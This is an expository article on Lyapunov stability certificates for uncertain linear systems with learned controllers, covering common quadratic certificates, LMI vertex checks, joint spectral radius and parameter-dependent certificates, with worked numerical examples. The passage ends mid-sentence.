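# Lyapunov certificates adapted to parameter uncertainty for learned controllers

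## What does a Lyapunov certificate prove about an uncertain system?

A Lyapunov certificate is a mathematical proof that a controlled system returns to rest after a disturbance. Around 1890, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that stability can be proved without computing trajectories, by finding a function of the system's state, similar to an energy, that decreases at every moment whatever state the system is in. Engineers rarely know the physics of a real system exactly, but they may know that a mass or a friction coefficient lies in some range. The set of all values they consider possible is called the uncertainty set, and a certificate for an uncertain system has to prove stability for every value in it. Such a certificate is needed more when the controller is learned, because training only shows how the controller performed in the conditions that came up during training.

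### From a feedback gain to a proof

Let time run in steps, numbered k. The state x(k) is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, u(k) is the input that the controller applies, and two matrices A and B describe the physics:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k).

A linear feedback sets u(k) = K x(k), where the matrix K is the gain. Substituting gives x(k+1) = (A + BK) x(k). The system together with its controller is called the closed loop, and M = A + BK is its matrix. After k steps the state is M^k x(0), so it converges to zero from every starting state exactly when M^k converges to zero. This happens when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

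A two-state example from the lecture notes *Linear quadratic regulator* (2009) can model a cart on a frictionless track. Each step adds the velocity to the position and the push u to the velocity, so A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [0; 1], where semicolons separate rows. With the gain K = [−0.25 −1], the push opposes both displacement and velocity. The closed-loop matrix is then M = [1 1; −0.25 0], whose eigenvalues both equal 0.5, so the cart comes to rest.

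For one known matrix the eigenvalues settle the question. They stop being enough once the matrix can change while the system runs, and checking them at every point of a continuous range is impossible by enumeration. Lyapunov's route copes better with both difficulties. Take V(x) = x'Px, where the prime denotes the transpose and P is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, meaning that V is positive for every nonzero x. One step of the closed loop changes V by

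V(Mx) − V(x) = x'(M'PM − P)x.

If M'PM − P is negative definite, V is a Lyapunov function. It falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step, so the state must go to zero. We can find P by choosing any positive definite Q and solving the discrete-time Lyapunov equation, M'PM − P + Q = 0, which is linear in the entries of P. For a stable M, the lecture notes *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019) give the solution as the sum Q + M'QM + (M²)'QM² + …, so V(x) is the total of x'Qx along the future trajectory. They also show that a linear system is stable if and only if it has a quadratic Lyapunov function, so when M is a single known matrix, the quadratic test rejects no stable system.

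For the cart, let Q be the identity and write P = [p q; q r]. The matrix equation reduces to three ordinary ones:

- −0.5q + 0.0625r + 1 = 0
- p − 1.25q = 0
- p − r + 1 = 0

Their solution is p = 85/27, q = 68/27 and r = 112/27, or roughly P = [3.15 2.52; 2.52 4.15]. Starting the cart at position 1 with velocity 1 shows what P adds:

| Step | State | Distance from rest | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 12.33 |
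| 1 | (2, −0.25) | 2.02 | 10.33 |
| 2 | (1.75, −0.5) | 1.82 | 6.27 |
| 3 | (1.25, −0.4375) | 1.32 | 2.96 |

The ordinary distance grows at first because the cart is still rolling away. V decreases at every step, including the first, by the square of the distance at the start of that step.

The same fact has a geometric form. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 fill an ellipse X. The largest eigenvalue of P is about 6.22, so the squared distance from the origin is at least V/6.22, and each step leaves at most 84% of V. Because V is quadratic, each step maps the ellipse into a copy of itself scaled by the square root of 0.84, about 0.92. A set with this property, MX ⊆ λX for some λ below 1, is called a contraction set. Contraction sets need not be ellipses. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) states the stability requirement in this form and uses polyhedra.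 The factor 0.92 is a guaranteed rate, but it is pessimistic here because M's eigenvalues are 0.5. A different Q would tighten it.

### Uncertainty and the corner check

Now suppose the cart's mass is uncertain, so that a push u changes the velocity by b·u, with b somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With the same gain, the closed-loop matrix becomes M(b) = [1 1; −0.25b 1−b]. Its spectral radius is below 1 for every fixed b between 0 and about 2.29, so the closed loop is stable for every fixed b in the uncertainty set.

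The P computed for b = 1 does not prove it. That P works from about b = 0.85 up to about 2.27, but at b = 0.5 a cart at position 0 with velocity 1 sees V rise from 4.15 to 6.70 in one step, although the spectral radius there is only 0.79. The fault lies with this P. The matrix P = [1 1; 1 4] does better. The decrease condition asks that P − M'PM be positive definite, and this matrix comes out as

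- [0.1875 −0.125; −0.125 1] at b = 0.5,
- [0.1875 0.125; 0.125 3] at b = 1.5.

Both are positive definite. These two checks prove the decrease for b = 0.73 as well, and for every other value in the range.

Checking the two end matrices is enough because M(b) is affine in b, meaning every entry is a constant plus a multiple of b. Each M(b) in the range is therefore a weighted average of the two end matrices, so for any state x, M(b)x lies on the segment between the images of x under those matrices. If both images lie inside the shrunken ellipse, so does the segment, because an ellipse is convex. The same argument works for any convex contraction set and any number of parameters, provided the uncertainty set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

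In algebra the step takes slightly more care, because M appears twice in P − M'PM. A standard rule for block matrices, the Schur complement, turns the condition into the equivalent requirement that

[P M'P; PM P]

be positive definite, and here M appears once in each entry that contains it. With P fixed, the block matrix for an intermediate parameter is the same weighted average of the block matrices at the corners, and an average of positive definite matrices is positive definite. Peet (2023), in *LMI Methods in Optimal and Robust Control*, proves the general statement: such a condition holds on the whole polytope if and only if it holds at the corners. Nothing is lost by looking only there.

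The certificate must use the same P for all parameter values, because a system can have stable eigenvalues at every corner of the parameter range and still be unstable between them. Take the matrix N(δ) = [0 3(1−δ); 3δ 0] with δ between 0 and 1. At either end, both eigenvalues are zero and every state reaches zero within two steps. At δ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are ±1.5 and some states grow by half at every step.

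The block matrix depends affinely on the unknown entries of P, so requiring it to be positive or negative definite is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) explains that this form is useful because the solutions of an LMI form a convex set, and polynomial-time algorithms can either find a solution or establish that there is none. To find P for an uncertain system, one writes the block condition at every corner, with the same P in each, and gives all the conditions to a solver together.

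The gain can be an unknown too. The products of K and P then spoil the affine form, but a change of variables repairs it. Masti, Fabiani and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems*, use the standard version: set X equal to the inverse of P and W = KX, and require at each corner (Aⱼ, Bⱼ) that

[X (AⱼX + BⱼW)'; AⱼX + BⱼW X]

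be positive definite. Once a solver has found X and W, the gain is K = WX⁻¹.

One limit is the number of corners. A box of k independent parameters has 2ᵏ corners, so ten parameters mean 1,024 matrix conditions. If every entry of an n-by-n matrix has its own interval, the count is 2 to the power n². *A new vertex result for robustness problems* (2007) reduces this to 2 to the power 2n for quadratic stability, from 65,536 to 256 when n = 4. The growth is still exponential, and the underlying problem is NP-hard.

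The other limit is that the matrices must depend affinely on the parameters. If a parameter enters through a square or a sine, the matrices form a curved set that has no corners to check. The usual remedy is to enclose this set in a polytope, but that adds matrices that no parameter value produces, and the search may fail because of them. Masti and colleagues avoid the enclosure by alternating two programs. One solves the LMI for the matrices collected so far, and the other searches the true set for a matrix that violates the proposed certificate's conditions and adds it to the collection. They prove that this process ends after finitely many rounds, either with a valid certificate or with proof that none exists within the numerical bounds the user chose.

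### One P for all parameters, or some P for each

Everything so far has asked for a single P that serves the whole uncertainty set. Write θ for the parameter, whatever it is, and M(θ) for the closed loop. Two statements look alike and differ greatly in strength:

- There is a P such that, for every θ, V(x) = x'Px decreases under M(θ).
- For every θ there is a P(θ) such that V(x) = x'P(θ)x decreases under M(θ).

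A common certificate uses the same matrix P for every value of the parameter θ, and control theory calls the property it proves quadratic stability. What Peet calls robust stability requires only that a P exist for each θ, so P may change with θ. By the converse theorem for single matrices, this is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1 at every θ, and a parameter-dependent certificate, whose formula contains θ, can express it. Quadratic stability implies robust stability, but the reverse is false, so a search for a common P can fail even when the loop is stable at every fixed θ. A test that rejects stable systems like this is called conservative.

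How much that matters depends on whether the parameter changes while the system runs. A frozen parameter is unknown but constant, like the mass of a cart loaded before the start. A time-varying parameter may take a new value in the uncertainty set at each step, as when the load shifts or the wind changes. For a frozen parameter, the second statement is enough to prove stability, because P(θ) exists for the true θ even if nobody knows which θ that is.

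That reasoning fails when the parameter varies with time. At step k, the matrix P(θ(k)) guarantees a decrease in V measured with P(θ(k)), but the next step measures V with P(θ(k+1)), and switching matrices can add more to V than the step removed. In continuous time, Peet shows the same difficulty as an extra term in the derivative of V, which comes from the change in P and may have either sign. The matrices N(0) and N(1) from above give an extreme example. Each alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if δ alternates between 1 and 0, starting at 1, the state (1, 0) goes to (0, 3), then to (9, 0), and keeps growing ninefold every two steps.

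A common certificate uses one function V that decreases under every possible system matrix, so V decreases along every sequence of parameters, however fast they change. This guarantee is stronger than necessary if the parameter is constant, and a common certificate may not exist. Requiring V to be quadratic can be too restrictive even when the parameter varies arbitrarily. Peet gives a two-state continuous-time system that stays stable under every variation but has no common quadratic certificate; the larger of two quadratic functions proves its stability. Boyd and colleagues state that, for continuous-time systems of this kind, stability under every variation is equivalent to the existence of a convex Lyapunov function, which need not be quadratic.

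### What training leaves unproved

A learned controller is one that an optimisation procedure produces from data or simulated runs. It may still be a gain K. Policy gradient methods adjust the entries of an initial K step by step in the direction that lowers a cost function. Other methods use recorded inputs and states to work out which A and B are possible, and compute K from those. The controller may also be a neural network that maps the state to the input. The closed loop is then nonlinear and no single matrix M describes it, but V must still fall along every trajectory.

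Much of the theory studies the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the problem of finding the linear feedback that minimises the sum over time of x'Qx + u'Ru, a quadratic cost on states x and inputs u in which the designer chooses the weights Q and R. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) points out that a feedback gain computed as if a learned model were exact can overfit to that model's errors. This is one motive for domain randomization, which trains a controller on its average performance over parameters drawn from a chosen distribution. The support of the distribution is the set of all parameter values it allows.

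A low cost does not by itself imply stability. *Linear quadratic regulator* shows this with the system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), whose state doubles at every step without input. With Q = 0 and R = 1, the cost counts only the input, so the optimal controller applies none and the state grows without bound at zero cost. Weights that penalise every direction of the state fix this, but a finite training run can still hide a slow instability. A loop with spectral radius 1.01 multiplies a small deviation by only 2.7 over a hundred steps, which may hardly show in the score.

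Even an exact cost over infinite time speaks only for the parameters at which someone evaluated it. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, replace the average over the distribution by an average over finitely many sampled systems, as any practical method must. For each sampled system j the cost calculation solves

Pⱼ = Q + K'RK + (Aⱼ + BⱼK)'Pⱼ(Aⱼ + BⱼK),

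which is the Lyapunov equation again, with Q + K'RK in the place of Q. If Q is positive definite, Pⱼ is a genuine certificate for system j. Training of this kind therefore produces certificates as a by-product, one for each sample, and in the weaker order of the two quantifiers. Pasdar and Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, choose their step size so that every sampled system stays stable throughout training, and that guarantee too extends to the samples alone.

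A loop that is stable at every sample can still be unstable between samples, as N(δ) showed with perfect behaviour at both ends and growth in the middle. Modares notes more generally that stability on the samples does not certify the rest of the support. More samples help to find large unstable regions, but help much less with small ones. If the loop is unstable on a part of the support with probability 1%, a hundred independent draws miss that part entirely about 37% of the time.

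## Why does a single quadratic certificate fail as the uncertainty grows?

Widening the uncertainty set adds conditions on the common matrix P and removes none, so the set of suitable matrices can only shrink. At some width it may become empty, even though the closed loop is still stable with a comfortable margin at every fixed parameter value.

Modares gives a small example. The system is x(k+1) = A(η)x(k) + u(k), with

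A(η) = [0.4 1−η; η 0.4]

and η somewhere between 0 and 1. The controller applies no input, so K = 0 and A(η) is also the closed-loop matrix. At each step, each state keeps 40% of its own value and receives some of the other. At η = 0 the exchange runs only from the second state to the first, at η = 1 it runs only the other way, and at η = 0.5 it is even. The eigenvalues are 0.4 ± √(η(1−η)). The square root is largest at η = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so the spectral radius never exceeds 0.9.

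Yet no common certificate exists for this range. Applying A(1) and then A(0) multiplies the state by

A(0)A(1) = [1.16 0.4; 0.4 0.16],

whose spectral radius is about 1.30. Suppose that some contraction set X worked for every η, with a factor λ below 1. A(1) would map X into λX, and A(0) would map the result into λ²X. Repeating the pair would shrink X towards the origin, so the spectral radius of the product could be at most λ², which contradicts the value 1.30. Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of X, so it rules out polyhedra and all other shapes as well as ellipses. The growth shows up within a few steps: under the alternation, the state (1, 0) goes to (0.4, 1), then (1.16, 0.4), (0.46, 1.32) and (1.51, 0.53).

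No quadratic function of the form V(x) = x₁² + p·x₂² decreases under both A(0) and A(1). Under A(0), the second state feeds into the first at full strength, so x₂² needs enough weight for V to decrease, and the condition is p > 1.42. Under A(1), the roles are reversed and the condition is p < 0.71.

### Widening the range step by step

Modares treats only the full interval from 0 to 1, so the thresholds below come from a separate calculation, which can be checked by hand. Let η = 0.5 + s, where s may lie anywhere between −r and r, and let r grow from zero. The table gives the largest spectral radius over all fixed η in the range, and the values of p for which x₁² + p·x₂² decreases throughout the range.

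| r | Range of η | Largest frozen spectral radius | Values of p that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | 0.90 | 0.43 to 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.90 | none |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | none |
| 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.95 | none |
| 1.05 | −0.55 to 1.55 | 1.01 | none |

The interval for p closes in on 1 from both sides and vanishes at r = 0.3. The value p = 1, which is P = I, survives longest. To see that it works for every r below 0.3, split the matrix into two parts:

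A(η) = 0.5·[0 1; 1 0] + [0.4 −s; s 0.4].

The first part swaps the two states and halves the length of the vector. The second rotates the vector and multiplies its length by √(0.16 + s²). By the triangle inequality, one step multiplies the distance from the origin by at most 0.5 + √(0.16 + s²). This bound is below 1 exactly when s is strictly between −0.3 and 0.3.

At r = 0.3 the range includes η = 0.8 and η = 0.2. The matrix A(0.8) = [0.4 0.2; 0.8 0.4] sends the state (2, 1) to (1, 2), and A(0.2) = [0.4 0.8; 0.2 0.4] sends (1, 2) back to (2, 1). A common certificate would have to decrease at both steps, which no function, quadratic or not, can do because the state returns to where it started. Every wider range contains the same two values of η, so no common certificate exists for any r ≥ 0.3.

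Frozen stability, meaning stability at every fixed η in the range, lasts until r reaches about 1.04, almost three and a half times the width at which the last common certificate disappears. While s lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the eigenvalues 0.4 ± √(0.25 − s²) are real and at most 0.9 in absolute value. Outside that interval they form a complex pair whose squared absolute value is 0.16 + (s² − 0.25) = s² − 0.09. This stays below 1 as long as s² is below 1.09, which means |s| is below about 1.04.

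Checking eigenvalues does not detect the failure. The largest frozen spectral radius stays at 0.9 until r is about 0.95. Alternating between the matrices at η = 0 and η = 1 makes the state grow, even though both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.4, which makes these two look like the safest in the interval.

### Measuring growth without choosing a certificate

A search for a common quadratic certificate can fail because one function has to serve every parameter value, because that function has to be quadratic, or because the uncertainty set contains matrices that the real system cannot have. Telling the first reason from the second requires a measure of stability that does not depend on the type of certificate. Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced one in 1960, the joint spectral radius. For matrices A₁, …, Aₘ, Parrilo and Jadbabaie (2007), in *Approximation of the joint spectral radius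 using sum of squares*, define it as

ρ(A₁, …, Aₘ) = lim (k → ∞) max ‖A_σ(k) ··· A_σ(2) A_σ(1)‖^(1/k),

where the maximum runs over all products of k matrices from the set, in any order and with repetitions. It is the fastest average growth per step that anyone could produce by choosing the order. For a single matrix it reduces to the ordinary spectral radius.

The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is below 1 exactly when the state goes to zero under every sequence of matrices from the set. This is equivalent to the existence of a common norm, a measure of length that every matrix in the set reduces. The unit ball of such a norm is a common contraction set, so if a certificate can have any shape, a common one exists exactly when the system is stable under arbitrary changes of the parameter. Ahmadi, Jungers and colleagues (2011), in *Joint Spectral Radius and Path-Complete Graph Lyapunov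 Functions*, note that a finite set of matrices is stable under every sequence if and only if its convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages, is.

The growth rate of any particular product gives a lower bound on the joint spectral radius, and a certificate gives an upper bound. In the example the two bounds are equal. The end matrices A(0.5 − r) and A(0.5 + r) are transposes of each other, and the largest eigenvalue of their product is (0.5 + √(0.16 + r²))². The product covers two steps, so the growth per step is at least the square root of this eigenvalue, 0.5 + √(0.16 + r²). The calculation with P = I gave the same number as an upper bound, so the joint spectral radius is exactly this value. It is 0.95 at r = 0.2, 1 at r = 0.3 and 1.14 for the full interval from 0 to 1.

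In this example, the whole gap between 0.3 and 1.04 comes from requiring one certificate for all parameters. The quadratic shape does not contribute to the gap, since a quadratic function attains the exact value. The uncertainty set is not too large either, because every matrix in it belongs to some admissible η.

Whether that makes the test conservative depends on how η changes over time. If η can jump between 0.2 and 0.8 from one step to the next, the state can alternate between (2, 1) and (1, 2) forever, so the search is correct to fail. If η is constant, that sequence cannot occur, and we cannot infer from the failure whether the real system is stable. Certificates that vary with η, or with the part of the range containing η, can still prove stability in that case.

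### What the quadratic shape costs

A single stable matrix always has a quadratic certificate x'Px, and *Details and Proofs for: Stability Analysis of Multivariable Digital Control Systems with Uncertain Timing* (2019) shows that P can be chosen to prove a decay rate arbitrarily close to the spectral radius. The square root of x'Px is a norm, equal to the ordinary length of x after a change of coordinates. A common P for several matrices therefore requires one coordinate system in which they all shorten every nonzero vector. Such a coordinate system may not exist, even if the matrices all shorten every nonzero vector in some other norm.

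Parrilo and Jadbabaie illustrate this with a pair based on a construction by Ando and Shih:

A₁ = [1 0; 1 0] and A₂ = [0 1; 0 −1].

A₁ sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁), and A₂ sends it to (x₂, −x₂). Neither can increase the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, and A₁ fixes (1, 1), so the joint spectral radius is 1. Let P = [p q; q t] be positive definite, and let γ bound the factor by which the length √(xᵀPx) can grow in one step. Applying A₁ to (1, 0) requires p + 2q + t ≤ γ²p, and applying A₂ to (0, 1) requires p − 2q + t ≤ γ²t. Adding the two gives 2(p + t) ≤ γ²(p + t), so γ is at least √2 for every P.

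Multiplying both matrices by 0.8 makes the system stable. Its joint spectral radius is 0.8, and each step maps the square with corners (±1, ±1) into a copy scaled by 0.8. The best quadratic bound on that radius is 0.8·√2, or about 1.13, which exceeds 1, so no common quadratic certificate exists. The system is stable even if the parameter changes at every step, so the certificate fails only because its level sets must be ellipses.

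This loss is bounded. Ando and Shih proved that a set of n-by-n matrices has a common quadratic certificate if its joint spectral radius is below 1/√n, and that this threshold cannot be raised. The proof uses John's theorem, which says that for any convex body X symmetric about the origin there is an ellipsoid E with E ⊆ X ⊆ √n·E. Take X to be the unit ball of a norm in which every matrix in the set multiplies the length of a vector by at most ρ. Each matrix then maps E into ρX, which lies inside ρ√n·E. If ρ√n is below 1, every matrix maps E into a smaller copy of E, so E defines a common quadratic certificate. The guarantee covers joint spectral radii below about 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.5 in four, and only 0.1 in a hundred.

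*Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* proves that, for m matrices of any dimension, the best quadratic bound on the joint spectral radius is at most √m times the true value. For one uncertain parameter that enters affinely, only the two end matrices matter, so the quadratic bound overstates the growth per step by at most 41%. With k independent parameters there can be 2ᵏ corner matrices, so the guarantee weakens quickly as k grows.

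Typical losses can be much smaller than these worst cases. Parrilo and Jadbabaie tested a set of three randomly generated 4-by-4 matrices. The best quadratic function gave an upper bound of 9.76, a polynomial of degree four gave 8.92, and one product of the matrices showed that the true value is at least 8.91. The quadratic bound was therefore about 9% too high, compared with a theoretical worst case of 73%. One random example is too little to estimate the loss for the closed loops that engineers meet, but it shows that the worst case is a poor prediction.

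The best-known example of this failure is in continuous time. In 1999, Dayawansa and Martin constructed two 2-by-2 matrices that have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, although the system is stable however one switches between them. *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, 2023) explains how to prove the stability without a Lyapunov function. The proof uses a worst-case path, which at each point of the plane follows whichever of the two motions points further outwards. This path circles the origin and switches motions only on two lines through it. After one full turn the path is closer to the origin than it was at the start, so it converges, and every other path converges too. Liberzon adds that a much older paper by Pyatnitskiy contained an example with the same property, in a form that takes some effort to recognise.

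A related pair can be checked by hand. *Stability of uniformly bounded switched systems and Observability* (2012) credits Paolo Mason with the matrices

B₀ = [−1 −1; 1 −1] and B₁ = [−1 −3−2√2; 3−2√2 −1],

which are also stable under all switching. Scale P so that its upper left entry is 1, and let t be its lower right entry. Decrease under B₀ requires t to be below 3 + 2√2, and decrease under B₁ requires t to be above it. At t = 3 + 2√2 itself, a function exists that never increases under either matrix, but it does not strictly decrease in every direction. This pair sits exactly on the boundary of what a quadratic function can prove.

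Polynomial Lyapunov functions of higher degree can certify stability where quadratic ones fail. Mason, Boscain and Chitour (2004), in *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems*, prove that every continuous-time linear switched system that is stable under all switching has a common polynomial Lyapunov function. They also prove that no fixed degree is enough for all such systems, even for pairs of 2-by-2 matrices. Their proof takes a sequence of stable pairs that approaches a pair with a closed orbit. If a fixed degree were enough, the Lyapunov functions would converge to a polynomial with that orbit as a level curve. This is impossible because the orbit has a kink in its second derivative.

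In discrete time, Parrilo and Jadbabaie search for polynomial Lyapunov functions that are sums of squares, a condition that a linear matrix inequality (LMI) can express. For two matrices, their method is guaranteed to overestimate the joint spectral radius by at most 41% with quadratic functions, 19% with degree four, and 9% with degree eight. They roughly estimate that the computation grows with the sixth power of the state dimension for quadratic functions and the twelfth for degree four, so quadratic functions are still usually tried first.

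Ahmadi and colleagues recall a theorem by Blondel and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether their joint spectral radius is at most 1. A solver can decide whether a common P exists, but if none does, the system may be unstable under some sequence of matrices, or it may be stable and have no quadratic proof.

### When the uncertainty set contains too much

The way an engineer writes down the uncertainty can also ruin the search. In the worked example, the two off-diagonal entries of A(η) always add up to 1. Suppose that someone overlooks this link and records only that each entry lies between 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r. The set of matrices is then a square instead of a line segment, and one of its corners is

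[0.4 0.5+r; 0.5+r 0.4],

with an eigenvalue of 0.9 + r. From r = 0.1 on, this corner is unstable. The true set still has the common certificate P = I up to r = 0.3, but the larger set has none beyond r = 0.1.

Fixing this requires a more accurate description of the uncertainty, in this case one that keeps the link between the two entries. A better certificate would not help, even one that varies with the parameter, because no function decreases along every trajectory of an unstable matrix.

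Replacing the true uncertainty set with its convex hull makes a common quadratic certificate no harder to find, because by the corner argument any such certificate that holds on the set also holds on the hull. For a frozen parameter, however, the replacement can make a stable system fail the test. Suppose the system matrix can only be N(0) or N(1) from the previous section. Both matrices are stable, but their average is unstable, so any test that has to cover the average will fail.

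When a polytope encloses a curved set, only the parts of the polytope outside the set's convex hull make a common certificate harder to find. Adding corners brings the polytope closer to the hull, but each one adds a matrix inequality.

### A different gain can restore the certificate

All the thresholds so far are for the gain K = 0. A designer who is free to change K has the easier problem of finding some gain and some P that work together. Control theorists usually trace this idea to a 1985 paper by B. Ross Barmish on quadratic stabilizability, the question of when feedback can give an uncertain system a common quadratic Lyapunov function. The 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues then treated such problems systematically as LMIs, which made the search a routine computation.

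The previous section stated the design LMI that Masti and colleagues use, with the unknowns X = P⁻¹ and W = KX (many texts write Y for W). It follows in one step from the condition for a fixed gain, that [P M'P; PM P] be positive definite. Multiplying this block matrix on the left and on the right by the block-diagonal matrix with X in both places preserves positive definiteness and gives

[X XM'; MX X].

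At corner j, substituting W = KX gives MX = AⱼX + BⱼKX = AⱼX + BⱼW, so every entry is linear in X and W. All corners share X and W, so one solution gives one gain and one certificate for the whole uncertainty set.

In the worked example the input acts on both states directly, since B = I. One solution for the full interval from 0 to 1 is X = I with

W = K = −[0.4 0.5; 0.5 0.4].

This gain cancels the matrix A(0.5), so the closed-loop matrix becomes [0 0.5−η; η−0.5 0], which rotates the state by 90° and scales its length by |η − 0.5|. This factor is at most 0.5 on the full interval, so P = I is again a common certificate. It remains one for every r below 1, whereas with zero gain it stops being one at r = 0.3.

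A much smaller correction is enough. With K = −0.15·[0 1; 1 0], the part of A(η) that swaps the states has strength 0.35 instead of 0.5. One step then multiplies the length by at most 0.35 + √0.41, or about 0.99, for every η between 0 and 1. Nor does the controller need to act on both states. If the input reaches only the second state, so that B = [0; 1], the gain K = [−0.5 −0.4] works together with P = [1 0; 0 3]. The matrix P − M'PM is then

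- [0.09 −0.4; −0.4 2] at η = 0,
- [0.09 0; 0 3] at η = 1.

Both are positive definite, which proves the decrease for the whole interval.

Redesigning the controller cannot always make a single quadratic certificate work. *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (2024) gives a system with two modes that has no common quadratic control Lyapunov function, that is, one that a suitable input can make decrease in either mode. Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, in *Conditions for Uniform Solvability of Parameter-Dependent Lyapunov Equations with Applications*, study continuous-time systems in which the gain may depend on the parameter, as it can when the controller measures the parameter while running. They note that requiring a constant gain makes the conditions conservative. For chains in which each state is driven only by the next one, they show that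 no choice of gains, even varying ones, leads to a common P unless each coefficient linking the states keeps the same sign over the whole parameter set.

A learned controller's gain K is usually trained before the search for a stability proof begins. Only P is then unknown, so the search lacks the design LMI's freedom to choose K as well. In the worked example, training could easily produce a gain close to zero. Every frozen system is stable without input, so a cost that penalizes input heavily favours a small gain, and training runs with a constant η would never show the growth caused by alternating between values. For the zero gain, the LMI has no solution once r reaches 0.3. The design LMI has a solution over the full interval, but it proves the stability of a different controller. The engineer can adopt that controller and accept a change in performance, or keep the trained gain and look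 for a certificate that is not common to all parameter values.

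## How can the certificate be made to depend on the parameter?

A parameter-dependent certificate x'P(θ)x proves stability for a constant parameter if P(θ) and P(θ) − M(θ)'P(θ)M(θ) are positive definite for every θ in the uncertainty set. A solver cannot search over all functions P(θ), so one first chooses a formula with finitely many unknown coefficients. The simplest formula is affine, P(θ) = P₀ + θ₁P₁ + … + θₖPₖ, which has k + 1 unknown symmetric matrices instead of one.

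This is enough for the example from Modares, whose matrix A(η) = [0.4 1−η; η 0.4] has no common certificate for η between 0 and 1. The following affine certificate covers the whole interval. It comes from a separate calculation, not from Modares:

P(η) = [η+0.1 0; 0 1.1−η].

At η = 0 this P gives the second state eleven times the weight of the first, and at η = 1 the weights are reversed.

| η | Diagonal of P(η) | P(η) − A(η)'P(η)A(η) | Its smaller eigenvalue |
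|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 1.1 | [0.084 −0.04; −0.04 0.824] | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.35, 0.85 | [0.241 −0.19; −0.19 0.517] | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | [0.354 −0.24; −0.24 0.354] | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.85, 0.35 | [0.517 −0.19; −0.19 0.241] | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.1, 0.1 | [0.824 −0.04; −0.04 0.084] | 0.08 |

Five values do not prove anything about the values between them. For a common P, the two ends would have settled the matter. Here θ enters the product M'PM three times, once through P(θ) and twice through M(θ), so the condition is cubic in θ. Writing w for 1 − η and collecting powers gives

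P − A'PA = w³C₁ + w²ηC₂ + wη²C₃ + η³C₄,

where C₁ and C₄ are the matrices in the first and last rows of the table, and

- C₂ = [1.092 −0.92; −0.92 0.832],
- C₃ = [0.832 −0.92; −0.92 1.092].

All four matrices are positive definite and their weights are never negative, so V decreases for every η from 0 to 1. The corners involve only C₁ and C₄, so checking only the corners would not have revealed a failure in C₂ or C₃.

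A certificate that passes at every corner can still fail between them, as the family N(δ) = [0 3(1−δ); 3δ 0] from the first section shows. The matrix [1 0; 0 10] is a valid certificate at δ = 0, and [10 0; 0 1] is valid at δ = 1. Halfway between them, P is 5.5 times the identity, while N(0.5) multiplies the length of every vector by 1.5, so V more than doubles at each step. To make corner checks sufficient again, one can add conditions that force the worst case to occur at a corner, or rewrite the inequality so that P and M are no longer multiplied together.

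### Convexity in each parameter

*Affine parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions and real parametric uncertainty* (Gahinet, Apkarian and Chilali, 1996) takes the first route for continuous-time systems. Suppose the uncertainty set is a box, with a separate interval for each parameter. For a fixed state x, let f(θ) be the change in V, which has to be negative. If f is convex in each θᵢ when the other parameters are fixed, then moving θᵢ to at least one end of its interval does not lower f. Doing this for each of the k parameters in turn moves θ to a corner of the box. The largest value of f is therefore at a corner, so it is enough to check that f is negative at the corners.

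This property is called multi-convexity. It asks for less than ordinary convexity: the function θ₁θ₂ has it, although it is not convex.

In continuous time the decrease condition is that M(θ)'P(θ) + P(θ)M(θ) be negative definite. This expression is quadratic in θ, and its second derivative in θᵢ is 2(Mᵢ'Pᵢ + PᵢMᵢ), where Mᵢ is the matrix that θᵢ multiplies in M(θ). The complete test for a frozen parameter therefore consists of

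- P(θ) positive definite and M(θ)'P(θ) + P(θ)M(θ) negative definite at each of the 2ᵏ corners,
- Mᵢ'Pᵢ + PᵢMᵢ positive semidefinite for each of the k parameters.

Every line is an LMI in P₀, …, Pₖ. Gahinet and colleagues concede that the construction is somewhat conservative. A system can be stable without any convexity in its parameters, so the second line may rule out valid certificates.

The discrete-time version is harder because of the cubic term. Cox, Weiland and Tóth (2018), in *Affine Parameter-Dependent Lyapunov Functions for LPV Systems with Affine Dependence*, worked it out and pointed out that, contrary to earlier claims, it does not follow from the continuous-time result. Half the second derivative of M'PM − P in θᵢ is

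Mᵢ'P(θ)Mᵢ + M(θ)'PᵢMᵢ + Mᵢ'PᵢM(θ).

The first term is positive semidefinite whenever P(θ) is positive definite. Cox and colleagues drop it and require the other two terms to be positive semidefinite at every corner. They are mainly interested in parameters that change at a limited rate, and without the first term this condition does not depend on the rate.

In the example, dropping the term leaves no valid certificate. Let P₁ = [a b; b c] be the part of P that η multiplies. The upper left entry of the remaining two terms is 0.8b at η = 0, and the lower right entry is −0.8b at η = 1. Neither may be negative, so b = 0. Each matrix then has a zero on its diagonal, so its off-diagonal entries must also be zero, which gives a = c. The remaining diagonal entries are −2a at η = 0 and 2a at η = 1, so a = 0. Therefore P₁ = 0, which makes P a common certificate, and no common certificate exists on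 this interval.

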